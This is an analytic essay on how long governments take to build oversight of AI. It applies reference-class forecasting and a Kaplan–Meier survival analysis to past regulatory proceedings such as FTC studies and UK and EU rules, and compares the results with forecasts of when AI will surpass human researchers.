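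In ICN's 2009 survey, one authority's studies took from one to 30 months. Its legal powers were presumably much the same for all of them, so most of that range must come from differences in subject and staffing. ICN warned that staffing can shorten or lengthen a study. Teams most often had two or three full-time staff. The Yackees found that rules also moved faster in departments with larger budgets.

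More staff can shorten the work on a study, but not the time spent waiting for responses. If a study needs 36 months of one person's work, three people could finish it in a year and nine people in four months, if they could divide the work perfectly. But the FTC gave the chatbot companies 45 days to answer its questions, and the European Commission takes comments on a preliminary report for 6 to 12 weeks. Those two waits alone can take four months.

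### The cases that are easy to find

Google and the audit trail are the easiest examples of slow regulation to find because lawyers, journalists and parliamentary committees complained about the delays for years. Quick, uneventful studies get little attention. The 195 studies in ICN's survey included some on school books and school uniforms, which few people outside those markets have probably heard of. Cases picked because they are well known can't show how long a typical proceeding takes, and an article in The Regulatory Review makes the same criticism of the older literature on slow rules. Most of the 14,495 rules in the Yackees' study went from proposal to final version in well under two years.

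The Cato Institute also warns against arguing from anecdotes, such as a worker safety rule that spent three years in White House review. Pierce answers that people who know particular agencies well overwhelmingly regard slow rulemaking as a serious problem. These experts may remember the worst delays best, but the averages include many routine rules. For a new technology backed by powerful companies, the well-known cases may be a better guide than the averages.

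Court defeats also look worse than they are, because the press reports when a court sends a rule back to an agency but usually doesn't report how the agency then fixes it. Yackee and Yackee cite a study of 61 rules that one US appeals court sent back between 1985 and 1995. The agency recovered at least part of what it wanted in all but five cases.

Some biases make regulators look faster than they are. If a government never opened an inquiry, its delay can't appear in the table because there is no opening date. Rules that agencies quietly abandoned are also hard to find, as the FTC's unannounced withdrawals show. The table also leaves out cases where delay did no harm, because it includes only technologies that caught on. A regulator who spent three years studying a product that then failed would have lost nothing by waiting, but nobody cites such a case as evidence about delay.

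A study may also take longer because the market is harder to understand. The FTC took 12 months to study AI partnerships and 45 to study social media, but that difference can't show whether its staff worked more slowly on social media, or how much sooner a larger team would have finished.

A fairer test would follow every study an authority opened in a given year until the authority finished or dropped it. The Yackees did roughly this for the Interior Department's rules. ICN's survey is the closest equivalent for market studies, but it left out unfinished studies.

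## Forecasting when AI oversight capacity will arrive

If a US agency already had the legal power it needed and opened a study of AI in September 2025, as the FTC did, it would publish a binding rule between October 2027 and March 2029, assuming each stage took an ordinary amount of time. Where a government needs a new law first, the British and European cases suggest 2031 or 2032. These dates are probably too early, because averages of past durations usually leave out proceedings that never finished. Some prominent forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

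### Learning from similar cases

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes working on a team writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they needed about two more years. When Kahneman asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done, he learned that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

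The experienced member was describing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to base a forecast on. The team based its own guess on the work ahead, and nobody can foresee every delay. The record of earlier teams already included the delays, whatever their cause.

Forecasts of how long regulators will take also need to account for proceedings that haven't finished. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method for this in 1958, and medical researchers use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive. In an invented example of eight proceedings, five finished after 10, 14, 20, 30 and 44 months, and three are still running after 16, 24 and 50 months.

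If n proceedings are still running and under observation just before a given month, and d of them finish that month, the share that continues is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares for every month up to t gives S(t), the estimated share of proceedings still unfinished after t months.

| Month | Running just before (n) | Share that continues | Still unfinished, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
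| 14 | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 20 | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |
| 44 | 2 | 1/2 | 20% |

Five proceedings remain just before month 20, because two have finished and another has been running for only 16 months, so we don't yet know whether it will finish in month 20. The 16-month proceeding still counts in the first two rows, where it is part of the evidence that many proceedings take longer than 14 months.

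The estimated median is 30 months, the earliest point by which at least half of the proceedings have finished. The median comes out too low if we count only the five finished proceedings (20 months) or treat the three running ones as if they had ended today (22 months).

The method assumes that a proceeding with no observed end has the same prospects as others of the same age. That is reasonable for one that started recently, but not for one that the agency has abandoned, which will never produce a rule. If the agency dropped the 24-month proceeding, the calculation has to count abandonment as a separate outcome. The estimated chance of a rule within 44 months then falls from 80% to 70%, with a 15% chance that the agency has given up and a 15% chance that it is still working. Abandonment is common enough to matter, since six of the 13 proceedings that Lubbers timed under the FTC's special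 procedure produced no rule.

### Why the expected finish keeps moving later

The same table can forecast a proceeding that is already under way. If it is still running after s months, the chance that it will still be running after t months is S(t) / S(s). In the invented group, a new proceeding has a median finish at month 30. One that is still running after 15 months has a median finish at month 44, because its chance of still running is 40/75, or 53%, after month 30 and 20/75, or 27%, after month 44. Its median remaining time is therefore 29 months, almost as long as the 30 months for a new proceeding.

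The expected time remaining in a proceeding can grow even when nothing has gone wrong, because the quick proceedings have already finished and one that is still open is probably one of the slow ones. This effect disappears when a legal deadline limits every case, as it does for the CMA's 12-month market studies, because each month that passes leaves one month less.

The FTC's study of companion chatbots had been running for 15 months in December 2026. It can be compared with eight other 6(b) studies, of which six took between 12 and 64 months to finish and two were still unfinished when last reported. By the Kaplan–Meier method, about one in three studies that reach month 15 finish by month 27, and half finish by month 36. On that basis, the FTC has about a one-in-three chance of publishing in 2027, when Ferguson expects it to, and the median publication date is September 2028.

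Eight studies are a very small sample, and one more quick study would noticeably raise the odds. Ferguson also knows how far his staff have got, which is useful information, but Kahneman's team knew its own progress too and still underestimated how long its project would take.

### Adding the stages

The dates from October 2027 to March 2029 assume a 12-month study followed by a rulemaking of 13 to 30 months, or 25 to 42 months in total. Twelve months is the average study length in the 2009 survey of competition authorities. Thirteen months is the Cato Institute's median for major US rules, and 30 months is the median at the EPA's air pollution office, which writes technically difficult rules.

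However, two typical stages don't make a typical total. Suppose a study is equally likely to take 10, 12 or 30 months, and a rulemaking 10, 13 or 40. The medians are 12 and 13, which add up to 25. These are the nine equally likely totals:

| | Rulemaking takes 10 | Rulemaking takes 13 | Rulemaking takes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study takes 10** | 20 | 23 | 50 |
| **Study takes 12** | 22 | 25 | 52 |
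| **Study takes 30** | 40 | 43 | 70 |

The median total is 40 months, not 25, the sum of the two stage medians. A long delay in either stage makes the whole process long, and the chance that neither stage has one is only four in nine. Means can be added, so they are safer for estimating the total. The mean total is 38.3 months (17.3 plus 21).

The nine totals assume that the length of the study is unrelated to the length of the rulemaking. A contested subject probably slows both. If the two stages always ran slow together, the median total would fall back to 25 months, but the chance of the worst case, 70 months, would rise from one in nine to one in three.

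The table below applies real durations to a process that opened in September 2025.

| Route | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month study, rulemaking of 13 to 30 months | 25–42 | October 2027 to March 2029 |
| 36-month study, rulemaking of 13 to 30 months | 49–66 | October 2029 to March 2031 |
| 36-month study, contested rulemaking of 53 months | 89 | February 2033 |
| New law, at the pace of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI | 65 | February 2031 |
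| New law, at the pace of the UK's rules for buy-now-pay-later | 70 | July 2031 |
| New law, at the pace of the UK's rules for Google search | 83 | August 2032 |

The first three rows and the last row end with the final rule, so they leave out the time firms get to prepare. The EU and buy-now-pay-later rows end when firms first had to comply. The 53-month figure is Public Citizen's average for rules that began with an advance notice.

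For an agency with existing power, a reasonable range is late 2027 to early 2033, with dates around 2030 most likely. The first row is already out of date for the chatbot study, which has run for more than 12 months. The FTC could take longer than any row shows. Rules under its special procedure took an average of 5.6 years from proposal to completion, so a rule proposed on the day of a September 2028 report would become final in about April 2034.

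A binding duty is only one part of oversight capacity. The EU has had all four parts for general-purpose models since August 2026, at least on paper. The UK has the testers but no binding duties. Its AI Security Institute published its first trends report in December 2025. If a law and a first duty took as long to follow that report as they took to follow the CMA's report on Google, British AI companies would first have to comply with a binding duty in February 2032.

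### Forecasts of AI capability

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even the best, than give up the AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

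Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues projected the trend in several ways. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that fit METR's estimate, gave a median date of February 2027. Extending the speed-up that AI company staff report in their own work gave mid-2028.

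Other forecasts have moved in the same direction. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if, without any attempt to slow down, none existed by the end of 2028.

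In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured only how much AI speeds up AI research. A system could be superhuman at that and still lack the data it needs to outperform experts in other fields. Tadepalli also thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. The narrow scope of METR's measurement is a good objection to forecasts about all white-collar work, but it matters less for rules on AI laboratories, because a government might want to oversee automated AI research itself.

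These forecasts are no more stable than the ones for regulators. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they had to explain a speed-up that had a probability of less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

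Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates, though. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the great majority of its panel's forecasts predicted much less progress than AI company leaders did when they warned that superintelligence was imminent.

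If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, only the fastest route in the table above could produce a new US rule in the same year, and the chatbot study has already missed that route's first stage. If it arrives around 2030, a rule has roughly an even chance of coming first. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deep use spreads slowly, regulators have more time for AI in hospitals, but not for AI that speeds up research inside the companies that build it.

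The two sets of dates also depend on each other. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but a government could. A legislature frightened by an AI capability could act sooner than any past case suggests.

### What forecasters expect from governments

The best forecasts of government action come from the same panel of AI experts and superforecasters, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to the EU's new powers and to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought companies' own restraint would replace government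 action.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued its export-control order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The order didn't count towards the forecast because both models had already been released. But it shows that a government can restrict a model long before it has a full system of oversight. A median forecast of 2030 for one restricted release therefore doesn't mean that staff, duties and routine testing powers will be in place by then.

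Forecasts of a new US law vary widely. In January 2025, 25 people on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* forecast a 65% chance of a law before 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* had stricter conditions. Its final crowd forecast was 1%, and no law that met the conditions passed. That forecast is weak evidence of the crowd's skill, because Congress had almost no time left when it was made.

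In Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), 18 forecasters gave a 10% chance that before 2028 the US government would have a formal veto over the deployment of the most advanced AI. On Manifold, where people bet play money, a market listed beside *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* gave a 49% chance that the US would require a licence to develop such models by 2028. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a government that can refuse a licence comes close to having a veto.

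Betting with real money hasn't produced a much better forecast. According to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, the price on the exchange Kalshi in early June 2026 implied a 17% chance that AI regulation would become law by the end of the year. But people had traded only about $7,100 on the question in all, and $31 in the previous day, so one person with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price.

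For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 US specialists discussed and rated 11 kinds of legal measure over three rounds in January and February 2025. They had little confidence that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

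Most of these questions are about new legislation. RAND's crowd forecast excluded executive orders and new agency rules under existing law, which were the quickest routes in the cases so far. A low chance of an AI law therefore doesn't indicate how much an agency might do without one.

Political pledges are usually much more optimistic. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks that includes independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

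The UN took 17 months to appoint the members of its scientific panel on AI after agreeing to create it. A short, voluntary framework by November 2027 is possible, especially if it borrows from existing testing agreements. But companies wouldn't have to follow it until governments wrote it into their own laws, which can be slow even after a government promises to act. The British government promised to regulate buy-now-pay-later loans on the day it received the Woolard Review, but lenders didn't have to follow the new rules until 65 months later.

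### Does law always trail technology?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early on, a society can still change a technology cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

The American law professor Gary Marchant and others later wrote about a "pacing problem". They argue that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts stay as slow as before or get slower, so the gap keeps growing. On this view, the forecast dates above are unsurprising, and regulators will fall further behind with the next technology.

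Google, instalment lenders and trading firms all became harder to regulate as they grew, which supports one half of Collingridge's dilemma. But regulators' ignorance explains little of the delay in these cases. British and American regulators established the main facts within 5 to 12 months, while passing legislation or building a database took years. A government that prepared its legal powers in advance could avoid much of that delay without predicting the technology.

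Lack of information is a bigger problem with advanced AI. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, even though Anthropic cooperated. A regulator without access to the company would know less.

The cellular case shows that law sometimes comes first, since nobody could sell the service until the FCC had written its rules. Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he advised choosing technologies and policies that remain easy to correct after a mistake. His advice fits trial rules with an end date, such as the trading halts of 2010, better than it fits requiring regulators to predict the future.

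### Can general laws fill the gap?

Some lawyers think the lag is largely an illusion. In a 1996 lecture on internet law, the US judge Frank Easterbrook argued that general rules on property and contracts would serve cyberspace better than a special body of law, partly because legislators make more mistakes when a technology is changing quickly. A company that uses AI to deceive customers or discriminate against job applicants may be breaking decades-old laws, and if those laws count, the time to first duty is zero for much of AI.

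In the FCC's ruling on AI voices, Italy's order against ChatGPT, and the US export-control directive, officials acted under laws that legislators had written without today's AI in mind.

But an old law covers only certain harms, which in the Italian case meant misuse of personal data. A company that automates its own AI research may not have sold anything, deceived anyone or made any phone calls, so such laws may not apply to it. General law therefore narrows the gap most for products on sale and least for the capabilities that worry forecasters in 2027.

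Enforcing an existing law can also be slow. A court annulled Italy's fine against OpenAI after 16 months, and whether OpenAI had broken the privacy law was still unresolved in 2026. An existing duty does little if companies can't tell what it requires.

### Are early rules worse than late ones?

Early rules can lock in a wrong guess, as the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act could have done with general-purpose models. Companies also build their products around a rule, and those that have already paid to comply with a bad one can end up defending it. But the FCC's years of planning for cellular service probably cost consumers tens of billions of dollars.

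However, legislators have corrected early mistakes. The EU added a chapter on general-purpose models before the AI Act passed, and postponed the high-risk duties when the standards were late. Both changes took less work than starting from nothing would have. When rules come late and the harm is irreversible, later changes to the rules can't repair it.

Much of this argument depends on how fast AI improves. If very capable AI is a decade away, another year or two of study would do little harm. If it arrives in 2027, waiting for better evidence could make correction impossible. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control over its future that year. He also warns against plans that work only if there is more time than that, and equally against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

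While forecasters disagree by years, it is easier to justify duties that would be worth having whether or not AI progress slows than a ban on whole classes of AI. Protecting a model from theft and reporting serious incidents, for example, cost a company fairly little if progress slows and matter a great deal if it doesn't.

### Could AI speed up regulators too?

Past durations may also be a poor guide because AI can do some of a regulator's work. Agencies have already begun to use it.

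- In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Its top lawyer thought that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Some of its staff were alarmed, since mistakes in its rules can affect the safety of aircraft and pipelines.
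- In July 2025 The Washington Post reported that the US housing department had used an AI tool to help decide the fate of more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. An employee said that the tool had misread the law in several places.
- In May 2025 the British government said that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and found nearly the same themes as officials had.

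The American examples mostly concern drafting or cutting rules, and no finished rulemaking yet shows how much time AI saves from start to finish. In the Google case, the CMA spent 12 months on fact-finding and 8 on designing the rules. By a rough calculation, AI that made this work ten times faster would have cut those 20 months to two and the total from 83 months to 65, a saving of 22%. Even instant analysis would have left 63 months, because most of the time went on legislation.

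AI would shorten rulemaking by a larger share when an agency already has the power to write a rule and spends most of its time on analysis. It can't shorten a 60-day comment period, and a court will still expect the agency to explain its decision and answer serious objections. Opponents can also use AI to write longer comments and better lawsuits. An agency that drafts a rule in 20 minutes and then loses in court may take longer overall than one that spent a year on the rule.

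The strongest reason to doubt that past durations will apply to AI is political urgency. China wrote binding rules in four months, and Britain had a team testing models within eight, because both governments thought the matter was urgent. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council that AI was changing economies and security faster than institutions could adapt. If enough governments agree that AI is urgent, they might respond to it more as they did to the crash of 2010 than as they did to online advertising. But urgency may not speed up every part of oversight, since after the crash trading halts took five weeks and a database took 14 years.

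A forecaster can start with how long each stage has taken in the past, then shorten the estimate only for stages that urgency can speed up. Recruiting testers or applying an existing law could take months. A new law might take two years instead of five if it is added to a bill already in progress, as the EU's ban on nudification apps was.

### Ways to shorten the lag

One proposal is to require companies to report regularly to the government, so that officials already have the facts when a question arises. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Guterres has also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from one another.

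Regular reporting would help an agency like the FTC, which was still collecting answers from chatbot companies eight months after its deadline. It would save less time when the agency is waiting for legislation. In the four slow cases that went from a report to a legal duty, fact-finding took between 4% and 22% of the total time. The regular reports would also have to be simple, because a large reporting system can take years to build, as the audit trail did.

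State reporting laws may also be challenged in court. According to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and a task force for this began work the next month.

Legislators can also pass a rule in advance that takes effect when AI reaches a certain capability. They would agree on the duty while the danger is still hypothetical, so nobody would have to wait for a new bill once the danger is real. The EU's stricter duties on AI models, which begin at a threshold of computing power, already work in much the same way.

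Choosing a legal trigger that a court will accept is difficult. Computing power is easy to count, but better methods can make a smaller model just as capable as a larger one. A trigger based on capability would track the danger more closely but be much harder to measure. Suppose a law applied once AI had doubled the pace of a company's research. METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of about two, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, so the company could argue that the duty had not begun and the government could argue that it had. A lower trigger, or one that only requires more testing, would make such a dispute less serious.

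Governments could also prepare early for the later stages, for example by hiring staff before a law passes, as Britain did for its Digital Markets Unit. They could also set themselves a deadline for introducing a law they have promised. British ministers have no such deadline, and the Google case lost the most time waiting for them to introduce the law.

Lifland and colleagues would rather slow the technology, through an industry-wide pause or a slower pace at the frontier, followed by an international agreement, because they believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. A voluntary pause could begin at once, without waiting for the stages above, but the industry is divided. Leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN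 chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The agreement that executives signed with Trump in September 2026 relies mainly on self-regulation, and without a binding rule, a company that pauses has to trust its rivals to do the same.
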